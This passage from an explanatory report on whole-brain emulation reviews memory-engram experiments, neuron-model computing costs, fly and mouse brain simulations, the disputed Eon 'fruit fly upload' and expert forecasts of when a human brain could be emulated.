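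First they removed transistors one at a time, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games they tested, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Removing one of the others sometimes stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that have no special connection to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specialized for Donkey Kong.

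Other methods had similar trouble. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A method that looks for shared patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording already knew what those signals were, and finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

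Jonas and Kording themselves raise the objection that a brain is not a chip. Neurons are noisier than transistors and have far more inputs, and a mammal's brain has more specialised regions. Their experiment also simulated only the start-up of each game. They concede that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, the kind of isolation that a good brain experiment aims for. But they argue that the chip should still have been easier to understand than a brain, because it is small and predictable, has only one type of transistor and can be observed completely.

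The chip study is a good warning about the methods it tested, but a poor basis for a forecast. Engineering students learn how such chips work, so the chip can be understood. The methods failed because they weren't suited to finding the right kind of explanation, and researchers can improve them by practising on systems whose workings they already know. The study also shows that a system can be copied without being understood. Because engineers knew how a transistor behaves, the wiring map was enough to run the chip's games, but the same map and a complete recording of the chip's activity didn't explain how it computes.

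### Where memories are

A copy of a person would need that person's memories, so anyone building one has to know what physically stores them. Neuroscientists call this physical trace an engram, and over the past 15 years they have learned to switch some on and off in mice.

In 2012, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT engineered mice so that neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, became sensitive to light if they were active during a frightening experience. The mice received electric shocks in one box. Later, when the mice were in a different box where nothing bad had happened, the researchers shone light on these neurons and the mice froze in fear. The next year, the laboratory created a false memory. The researchers made the neurons that were active in a harmless box sensitive to light, then reactivated them while the mice received shocks somewhere else. Afterwards,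 the mice were afraid of the harmless box.

These experiments show that activating particular cells can be enough to bring back a memory, or at least the fear that goes with it. They don't show which property of those cells stores the memory. It could be the strength of their synapses, which cells they connect to, how easily they fire, or the molecules inside them.

Experiments on synapses have given conflicting results. In 2015, a Japanese team used a light-sensitive protein that collects at recently strengthened synapses in the motor cortex. When light made the protein shrink those synapses, mice that had just learned to balance on a rotating rod lost much of the skill, which suggests that the strengthened synapses were storing it.

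The same year, Tonegawa's laboratory gave mice a drug that stops brain cells from making new proteins, just after the mice had learned to fear a box. The tagged cells didn't show the usual strengthening of synapses, and the mice no longer froze when they were put back in the box. But when the researchers activated the tagged cells with light, the mice froze. The laboratory proposed that the memory had survived in the pattern of connections among the cells, even without the strengthening.

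If the pattern of connections stores most of a memory, the kind of map made today already captures much of what an emulation would need. But if the memory is stored in precise connection strengths or molecules, even a complete map of this kind could miss it.

The researchers in these experiments knew what each mouse had learned because they had taught it, not because they had read the memory out of its brain. Freezing is also a crude sign of what an animal remembers. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, Middlebrooks (2025) chaired a panel discussion in which five specialists took up the harder challenge of decoding a "nontrivial" memory from a wiring map alone. To meet it, someone would have to use the map of a trained animal's brain to work out what the animal had learned, without being told.

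## What computer models of brains have reproduced

To build a working model of a brain, researchers write equations for how neurons respond to their inputs, connect the simulated neurons according to a wiring map or a guess at one, and have a computer calculate the resulting activity. They have done this for the whole brain of a fruit fly and, with far more guesswork, for a network with as many neurons as a human brain.

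### How a model neuron reaches a spike

The simplest spiking model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming signals charge the cell's membrane, and the charge steadily leaks away. If it builds up faster than it leaks, the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. The standard equation is:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

*V* is the voltage across the membrane, *V_rest* its resting value, *I* the incoming current and *R* the membrane's resistance. *R I* is therefore how far a steady current would eventually raise the voltage. The time constant *τ* sets how quickly the voltage responds. A computer can solve the equation approximately by moving forward in small steps of length Δt:

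V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt/τ) × [V_rest − V(t) + R I]

Suppose the neuron rests at −70 millivolts (mV), spikes at −55 mV and receives a steady current with *R I* = 18 mV. The voltage then moves toward −52 mV. If *τ* is 10 milliseconds and each time step is 5 milliseconds, every step covers half the remaining distance.

| Time | Voltage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −70 mV | The current starts |
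| 5 ms | −61 mV | Below threshold |
| 10 ms | −56.5 mV | Below threshold |
| 15 ms | −54.25 mV | Past −55 mV: the neuron spikes and resets to −70 mV |

With a weaker current of *R I* = 12 mV, the voltage would level off at −58 mV and the neuron would never spike. The steps in this example are too long to time the first spike accurately, which occurs at about 18 milliseconds in an exact solution. Brain models typically use steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

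In a network, each spike adds to or subtracts from the current in every neuron it reaches, depending on whether the synapse excites or inhibits. The program then updates all the voltages and repeats.

### What more detailed neurons add

Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons take little computation to run, but they leave out much of what real neurons can do, such as firing in bursts or changing their threshold. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who counted how many features of real firing each model could show and how many arithmetic operations it needed per millisecond of simulated time. A basic integrate-and-fire neuron showed 3 features and needed 5 operations. Izhikevich's own model showed 21 and needed 13. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which biologists derived from experiments on a squid's nerve fibre, showed 19 and needed 1,200.

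The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the flow of sodium and potassium through the channels in a neuron's membrane, so a modeller can change a channel and see how the spikes change. Izhikevich's model reproduces only the spikes, and its variables don't correspond to particular channels.

Both usually treat a neuron as a single point. Real neurons have branches that can process signals locally before passing them to the cell body. To capture this, modellers divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, although some models use thousands. At the most detailed level, researchers can simulate the individual atoms of an ion channel, but usually only for billionths of a second or less.

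The simplest models of synapses give each one a fixed strength. In others, the strength rises or falls briefly with use, and in some it changes for longer, depending on which of the two connected neurons fired first. Without lasting changes, a brain model can't form long-term memories. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation with no synaptic change at all would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to remember anything new.

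### How much computing a human brain would take

The computing needed for an emulation depends mostly on how much of this detail it must include. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum physics, and estimated what a human brain would need at most of them to run at normal speed. These are five of them:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory, in terabytes |
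|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Spikes and the changing state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each compartment | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* describes its estimates of the required computing power as debatable and good only to an order of magnitude. Its inputs for level 4 (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, not the 10¹⁸ it lists. This tenfold error matters little compared with the choice of level, because moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the required computing power by ten million.

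Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the estimates, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes.

The underlying issue is whether small details can be averaged away. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without following each atom, but they can't do the same for a turbulent fluid, where small-scale motion keeps affecting the large-scale flow. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain, like the laser, can be modeled at some level above single atoms without tracking everything below it. They concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Stimulating one neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision about what it senses, which gives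 some reason to doubt the assumption. But this shows only that single neurons can matter, and a level 4 model already allows for that.

Existing machines can meet some of these demands. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Colossus, an AI cluster that xAI built with 100,000 chips in 2024, could in theory exceed 10²⁰, though with less precise numbers. A speed of 10²⁰ is enough for level 4, but level 5 requires about a hundred times more and level 6 about a hundred thousand times more.

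Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic about electrical detail, estimating that a cluster close in scale to Colossus could run a human brain made of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Their estimate differs from Sandberg and Bostrom's mainly because they allow five compartments per neuron instead of about 10,000, or roughly one for each synapse. Their model leaves out neuromodulators and long-term learning. It might be enough, but only experiments can show whether it is.

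### Why moving data is the bottleneck

Memory and data transfer now limit large brain models more than arithmetic does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one modern graphics chip (GPU) can supply. But the simulation also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest GPU they considered holds 0.288 terabytes. The model must therefore be split across at least four to seven GPUs, which then have to exchange spikes constantly. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons gives a higher estimate of about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. He expects the human model to run slowly even then, because the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data.

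Brain models are hard to split up because each neuron sends its spikes to thousands of others, many of them stored on different chips. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, a model running as fast as a real brain has to finish this exchange 10,000 times a second. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, but the rate at which chips read memory has grown only by a factor of 1.6 and the rate at which they exchange data by 1.4. Over twenty years, that compounds to about 59,000 times faster processing, 110 times faster memory and 29 times faster links.

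One way around this is to update synapses only when a spike arrives. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second, this takes 10,000 synapse updates a second, compared with 100 million if the program updates every synapse at every step. The saving shrinks when neurons fire often, and detailed neuron models such as Hodgkin-Huxley's still need continuous updates. Intel's Hala Point, a computer built to work with spikes, has room for 1.15 billion simple neurons, many more than a mouse brain contains.

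A lack of computing power doesn't explain why there is still no convincing simulation of the worm. Schons points out that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has.

### A fly brain that predicts real neurons

The best evidence that a wiring map can produce useful predictions comes from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a leaky integrate-and-fire model of the adult brain, built from the FlyWire connectome, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In the model, each neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether its synapses excite or inhibit.

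When spikes spread from the sugar-sensing neurons in the computer model of the fly brain, the neurons that became active matched those that respond to taste in real flies and those that a fly needs to start feeding. Activating the model's water-sensing neurons also produced matching activity. The model correctly predicted how several tastes interact, such as attractive and unpleasant ones.

The team activated neurons in the model's feeding region, one of the areas where taste leads to movement, and noted which ones made motor neurons fire. They then tested these predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies, and the flies' behaviour supported the predictions. Separately, activating the model's antennal touch sensors switched on a small group of neurons already known to control antennal grooming.

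This is a success because the model was not just replaying recordings of those circuits, but it covers only short routes from sensation to action. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and that there was no flying, courtship or learning. The model has no hunger, hormones or changes in synapses, so its response to sugar doesn't change after eating, as a real fly's would. By the criteria for a minimal emulation, its wiring is good, but its neurons are too simple and it lacks plasticity.

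The result is compatible with the poor predictions that Randi and colleagues got from the worm's wiring. They tested pairs of neurons all over the worm's head, while Shiu and colleagues asked only which neurons carry a strong signal along a few important routes. A wiring map can reveal those routes yet fail to predict the rest of the brain's activity, which a full emulation would also have to get right.

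### The fly that was not uploaded

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the American start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and began to eat, while dots representing neurons flickered beside it. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the posts.

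The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. The team, which included Philip Shiu, combined his brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. It added a separate model of the fly's visual system. The result worked in a loop:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activated matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
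2. The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turned it into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body carried out the instruction for 15 milliseconds, which changed what the fly sensed.

A walking controller that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, rather than Eon's brain model, coordinated the six legs. A living fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a handful. The company acknowledges that its links between brain and body were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". It calls the visual activity "decorative" because that activity had little effect on behaviour, and says the work doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

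The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research on brain emulation, published a rebuttal, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Its main objection is that a body with built-in routines for walking and grooming can hide the failures of the brain attached to it. Even a random signal might produce fly-like behaviour if it triggered those routines. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment.

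Eon compares its command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict the car's path without simulating the engine. The comparison works for prediction, but it also supports the critics, because a car turns the same way whoever moves the wheel, so a smooth turn is poor evidence about the driver. A simple program with the rules "if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise, walk" could have produced a very similar video. Eon's post describes no test against such a program.

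Carboncopies wants tests of what happens inside the model: whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, whether it has the same internal compass, and whether it keeps the memories of the fly whose brain was scanned. The memory test matters most for calling a model an "upload". The visual model wasn't even a copy of one animal, since its builders used a general template of the circuit and trained it on a task.

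Andregg has since argued that uploading comes in degrees. That is true of emulation, but if any model that uses real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu and colleagues had already made one in 2024. Eon did useful engineering by connecting a brain model and a body in a closed loop, but the demonstration added little evidence that the brain model works. That evidence still comes from the earlier experiments on feeding and grooming.

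### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to model mammalian brains in biological detail. Sandberg and Bostrom describe its early target as one column of cortex, with about 10,000 realistically shaped neurons and 100 million synapses, running on a supercomputer with 8,000 processors. Claims about brain models have been exaggerated since at least 2009, when Markram said in a public talk that a model of a human brain could be built within ten years.

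In 2015 the Blue Brain Project published a model of a small piece of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The model was unusually detailed and reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons.

By then Markram had helped to launch the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European Union programme that began in 2013 and whose original goals included simulating the human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and the project changed its leadership and narrowed its aims. When it ended in 2023 it had produced brain atlases, shared research software and computers inspired by the brain, but not a working copy of a human brain.

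The failure is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a simulated human brain in ten years, but it is weaker evidence that one will take centuries. Neither project had a complete wiring map of any mammal's brain, so both had to fill in most connections with statistical rules, and faster computers couldn't make up for the missing data.

### Models as large as a mouse cortex or a human brain

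Computers have since become fast enough to run much larger models. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a model of a whole mouse cortex, built with the Allen Institute in Seattle. It has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and it runs on the supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron is modeled as a branching tree of compartments (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*). The published demonstration shows the cortex at rest. One second of simulated activity takes about 32 seconds to compute, according to a blog post by Liarokapis (2025), *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

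GeekWire reported that the researchers used the institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions. They couldn't copy the wiring of an individual mouse because no one has mapped it. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American team, called the run a "technical milestone". He said in the University of Electro-Communications' Japanese announcement that the long-term goal is to model whole brains, and eventually the human brain.

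The Digital Twin Brain, a model published in 2024 by a team at Fudan University in China, has 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on about 14,000 GPUs and, at its slowest, took almost two minutes to compute one second of activity. Schons reports that the team simulated about five minutes of activity in all.

The wiring came from scans of one researcher's brain. The team estimated how many neurons were in each 3-millimetre-wide cube of tissue and how strongly the cubes were connected. Each cube holds about two million neurons on average, and the scans couldn't show how those neurons connect to one another. The program filled in those connections at random, within statistical limits. It also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

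The team adjusted the Fudan model until its activity resembled the scans. Across the cortex, its correlation with the measured signal was 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model also predicted how people rated emotional images, with a correlation of 0.66. But brain scans average over huge numbers of cells, so many different wirings could match them equally well. The lobster circuit had the same problem with only three neurons. The Fudan model simulates brain scans at human scale, but it does not contain the researcher's memories, because the scans did not record the synapses that might hold them.

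### Why size is not fidelity

Neuron counts make progress look both faster and stranger than it has been.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Where the wiring came from | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex on IBM's Blue Gene, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | General layout of cortex | Mainly a test of computing |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Cell densities and typical connection distances | Resting activity and one eye reflex |
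| Fly brain, 2024 | Over 125,000 | 50 million | A complete map of one fly's brain | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Fudan human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | MRI and other scans | Signals in brain scans |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Databases of cells and connections | Resting activity |

The Fugaku model has less than half as many neurons as one that ran in 2006, but it is the better model, with more synapses and far more detail in each cell, and it runs nearly 200 times faster relative to real time. The cerebellum model has almost 80% as many neurons as a human brain, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum, but its builders tested its behaviour on only one reflex, which steadies the eyes. The fly model is by far the smallest of the five and has the strongest experimental support.

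A better measure of progress is how well a model predicts activity it wasn't trained on. One such test, ZAPBench, uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. Given 10 seconds of activity, a model has to predict the next 30 seconds for each neuron. Other researchers have proposed putting a virtual animal in unfamiliar surroundings and checking whether it behaves like a real one, but this isn't yet a standard test. Zanichelli and colleagues want to combine both kinds of test and add experiments that switch particular neurons on or off.

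No model of any animal comes close to passing all of these tests. More data would help even with the smallest brains. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis of models that learn the worm's activity directly from recordings, with few assumptions about its biology. According to that analysis, researchers would need almost ten times as many recordings as they now have to make such models highly predictive.

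## When experts expect a human brain emulation

Any date for a human brain emulation rests largely on judgement. Neuroscientists in a 2024 survey put it at around 2125. People who work on emulation tend to expect it sooner, and a few sceptics think it will take centuries.

### The survey of neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists from August to October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories. The other 279 had presented work at recent meetings of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

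The survey's definition of whole-brain emulation was strict. It meant a digital version of a brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm (*C. elegans*), one mouse and one human. These were the median answers:

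| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Few respondents thought the whole idea hopeless. Only 10.3% put the chance that a human emulation would ever be achievable below 10%.

The median dates put a mouse emulation 20 years after a worm emulation, and a human emulation 60 years after that. Yet a mouse has about 230,000 times as many neurons as a worm, while a human has only about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Money could explain the longer second gap, since Schons estimates that the first wiring map of a human brain would cost hundreds of times as much as the first map of a mouse's. Researchers also can't engineer people to have glowing neurons, as they do with mice.

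### What the respondents think stores a memory

The difficulty of emulation depends on what a copy has to include. In the survey, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in synapse strengths, rather than in molecular details.

The experts agreed much less about the critical scale, the finest level of detail someone would have to measure to read a memory from a brain. Most thought it safe to ignore the arrangement of atoms within molecules, but most also thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. Both views can be right, because molecules such as receptors help set the strength of a synapse. This is a problem for emulation, because most of today's wiring maps show very few molecules.

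Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with chemicals and stores it in the cold. This keeps the brain's structure but stops all activity. Asked to assume that the procedure had worked perfectly, respondents gave a median chance of 40% that such a brain would be enough, in theory, to build an emulation with the original's long-term memories. That estimate assumed that researchers had recordings only from other animals of the same species. The median rose to 62% if they had also recorded from the same animal while it was alive.

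The median estimate for an easier task, decoding at least some memories from the preserved brain, was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and around 10%. The engram specialists gave a lower median than the COSYNE group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few specialists that the difference could easily be chance.

### How much weight the survey can bear

The response rate was only 12.1% among the engram specialists and 7.3% in the COSYNE group, even though those who finished received $75 and $20 respectively. Of the 312 people who started, 230 finished. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading had no special reason to take part, although people with strong opinions are often more likely to answer surveys.

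The answer options were coarsest for late dates, which matter most for a claim about centuries. Respondents could choose years at ten-year intervals up to 2095, and after that only 2125, 2150, 2200 or "Never". Someone who meant 2112 and someone who meant 2136 would both have chosen 2125, and someone who meant 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never". The median of 2125 is therefore accurate to within a decade or two, but the 90% date of 2200 could stand for a much later date.

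The answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave only a 62% chance that an emulation was possible in theory, even with a complete map and recordings from the same animal. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200. The two medians may come from different people, but the gap suggests that many answered the question about dates as if feasibility were settled, or had a looser kind of copy in mind. Some commented that it was unclear what counted as an emulation.

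Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose in their preprint that two of the three authors work in brain preservation. McKenzie is an employee of Oregon Brain Preservation, a nonprofit, and Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, which sells preservation after death. Kendziorra also sits on the board of CryoDAO, the research association that funded the study. Organisations like these benefit if neuroscientists say that a preserved brain may hold a person's memories. However, the authors have published the questions and all the responses, so anyone can check their analysis.

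The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists don't agree that brain emulation is centuries away, but much weaker evidence about when it will arrive. Knowing a lot about neurons doesn't make someone good at forecasting technology, and nobody has a track record on this question because nobody has yet emulated a brain.

### Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios

Another approach is to break the problem into parts and estimate each one. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, did this with a method that replaces every unknown quantity with a random draw, repeats the calculation many times and counts how often each result comes up. An emulation arrives in his model once three things exist: affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Each run goes as follows:

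1. The program picks a level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons. The level determines *C*, the computing power the emulation needs.
2. It picks a budget for computers, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data on the price of computing. This gives *M(t)*, the computing power that a dollar buys in year *t*, which grows quickly and then levels off.
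4. It picks a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning begins. Scanning then takes about 10 years, give or take 10.
5. It picks how long neuroscientists need, from the same starting year, to learn to interpret the scans. This has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The hardware is ready in the year when *M(t)* × *B* = *C*. The emulation arrives when the slowest of the three parts does:

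T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose a run draws a requirement of 10²² operations a second, the figure for level 5 in the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, and a budget of $100 million. Each dollar must then buy 10¹⁴ operations a second. If computers become that cheap in 2055, scanning works by 2040 and scientists can interpret the scans by 2048, the run gives 2055, the latest of the three dates.

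Sandberg ran 100,000 such scenarios, then tried an older set of computing data and a curve that never levels off:

| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs that never got enough computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

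The medians count only runs that produce an emulation. In the main version, 80% of runs succeed, half of them by 2064, so only 40% of all runs have an emulation by then. With the older data, the median is five years earlier, but more than half the runs fail. Sandberg warns against reading these failure rates as the real chance of failure. They also leave out the possibility that brains can't run on computers at all, which he thought nobody could quantify.

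Assuming steady exponential growth in computing gives the latest date because that curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000. Changing this assumption alone moves the median date by 51 years. Sandberg writes that readers should take his predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

Computing power was the last part to arrive in 56% of the main runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Schons and others now think that data on real neurons are scarcer than computing power. If they are right, the date depends mainly on the fifth step, which Sandberg considered the hardest to estimate. His random draws almost never include a two-century delay in neuroscience, so the model isn't evidence against someone who expects one. The model also includes no budget for scanning, although a human wiring map could cost far more than the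 computers.

Under the model, the warning signs depend on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is hardware, people will see emulations of smaller animals long before a human one. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of little apparent progress. A long period without a convincing worm emulation is therefore compatible with either an early or a late date for human emulation.

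Some later publications give the wrong source for the 2064 figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), credits it to the 2008 roadmap. The figure comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, which borrowed the roadmap's levels of detail and computing requirements. The date is conditional on emulation arriving at all, and quoting it without that condition makes the forecast sound more certain than it is.

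### The prospects by 2063

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) asked how plausible emulation was by 2063. They listed four necessary technologies: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it. They were least sure whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect large amounts of data inside a living brain, and whether the people and institutions involved would cooperate or compete.

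From these two uncertainties they drew up four scenarios, and they judged the most likely to be one in which emulation exists and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. This gives little support to Sandberg's 2064, because the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability only just above 25%, and they chose 2063 as the end of their study period rather than calculating it. The probes may also matter less than they thought if researchers can learn to predict a neuron's activity from its wiring and molecules, as Zanichelli and colleagues hope.

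Alstott (2014) writes in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that forecasts often put emulation within a century, but that most consider only a fraction of the technologies it needs. One slow technology missing from a forecast could hold up all the others. This criticism applies to Sandberg's model, which has no step for building a body or for recording from living brains. Leaving out a necessary step can only make a forecast too early, so the criticism is a reason to push such dates back, though by an unknown amount.

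### From five years to centuries

The shortest timetable comes from Robert McIntyre of Nectome, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on the preservation method in the survey. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk in which he discussed the potential for uploading a human brain by 2028. He proposed that a team could scan every synapse within a year for less than $100 million. Schons hopes to map only a mouse brain for that sum. Nobody has done that yet, and less than two years remain in McIntyre's timetable.

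Eon Systems, the start-up behind the virtual fly, aims to emulate a mouse within two years. This too is hard to reconcile with the state of the field, since even Schons's optimistic estimate for the wiring map alone is five years. A looser mouse model could appear sooner, but it wouldn't copy any particular mouse.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute described human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Schons uses nearly the same words in his Asimov Press essay and finds it plausible that his readers will live to see it. These opinions aren't independent, because the institute's article is about the report that Schons wrote with Zanichelli, and one of their co-authors, Anton Arkhipov, works at the institute. Schons and his co-authors know the technical details better than most of the neuroscientists in the survey, but they also want to attract people and money to the field. They estimate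 that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and say they hope their report will draw in more. With so few people involved, a large increase in funding could change the timetable considerably.

The institute's article also says that emulating a whole fruit fly brain and a whole zebrafish brain could take three to eight years, or until 2029 to 2034. The median neuroscientist in the survey didn't expect even a worm emulation until 2045. This disagreement is more useful than the one about humans because it will be resolved soon. If neither the fly nor the fish has been faithfully emulated by the end of 2034, the article's "few decades" for a human will look too short as well. If both have been, the survey's dates for small animals will have been at least a decade too late, and its human date will deserve less trust.

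Rahnev and Miller give some of the longest estimates. Rahnev thinks uploading might take 200 years, and Miller guessed that mapping the brain's wiring alone would take centuries.

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The survey was about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of experience. Respondents thought brain simulations, a category that included whole-brain emulations, were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, with a median probability of 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems such as language models. But when asked which kind of digital mind would come first, they gave a median probability of 15% to a brain simulation and 50% to a machine-learning system.

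In their written answers, respondents pointed to the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its ambitious goals and to limits on scanning, computing and funding. Some expected emulation only in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence, if it came at all, though AI might also speed it up. The 15% is the forecast chance that a brain emulation will be the first digital mind, not the chance that anyone will ever emulate a brain. If a conscious language model were built in 2050, an emulation finished in 2060 would not count. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

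### Where "centuries" fits

Counting from 2026 makes the forecasts easier to compare. Two centuries from now is 2226.

| Forecast for a human brain | Date | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, for uploading | Possibly by 2028 | 2 |
| Schons and the Allen Institute | A few decades | Not stated more exactly |
| Sandberg, median if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 38 |
| Survey, 10% confident | 2075 | 49 |
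| Survey, 50% confident | 2125 | 99 |
| Survey, 90% confident | 2200, or possibly later | 174 or more |
| Rahnev | After about 2125, perhaps by 2225 | 99 to 199 |
| Miller, for the wiring map alone | Centuries | 200 or more |

"Centuries" fits Miller's guess and the later part of Rahnev's range. It may also fit the survey's 90% date, since respondents had few late years to choose from. It doesn't fit the survey's central estimate of about one century, Sandberg's main result, or the expectations of the people trying to build emulations, and it fits the forecasts for worms and mice even less.

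The evidence supports saying that copying a human brain might take centuries, but not that it will, because only the pessimistic end of expert opinion puts it that far away. Confident predictions of uploading by 2045, the date Ray Kurzweil gave, are also unsupported. The median neuroscientist in the survey put the chance at only 10% by 2075, and in Sandberg's main set of scenarios only 2.4% of the emulations that ever arrived did so before 2040.

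## Experiments on the neural correlates of consciousness

Even if we could reliably predict when a brain will be copied, we would not know when anyone will explain consciousness. Most laboratory work on explaining it is a search for the neural correlates of particular experiences. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 articles on recordings from electrodes inside people's heads. Surgeons usually implant these electrodes to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures, and some patients take part in experiments while they are in hospital. After about 30 years of searching by many methods, researchers still disagree about whether the correlates include the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead.

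### The same stimulus, seen and unseen

The standard method is to show a person the same stimulus many times, in conditions where they are conscious of it only some of the time, and compare brain activity between the trials where they were conscious of it and those where they weren't. The simplest way is to show an image so faint that people see it on some trials and miss it on others. Since the image stays the same, it can't explain the difference in brain activity.

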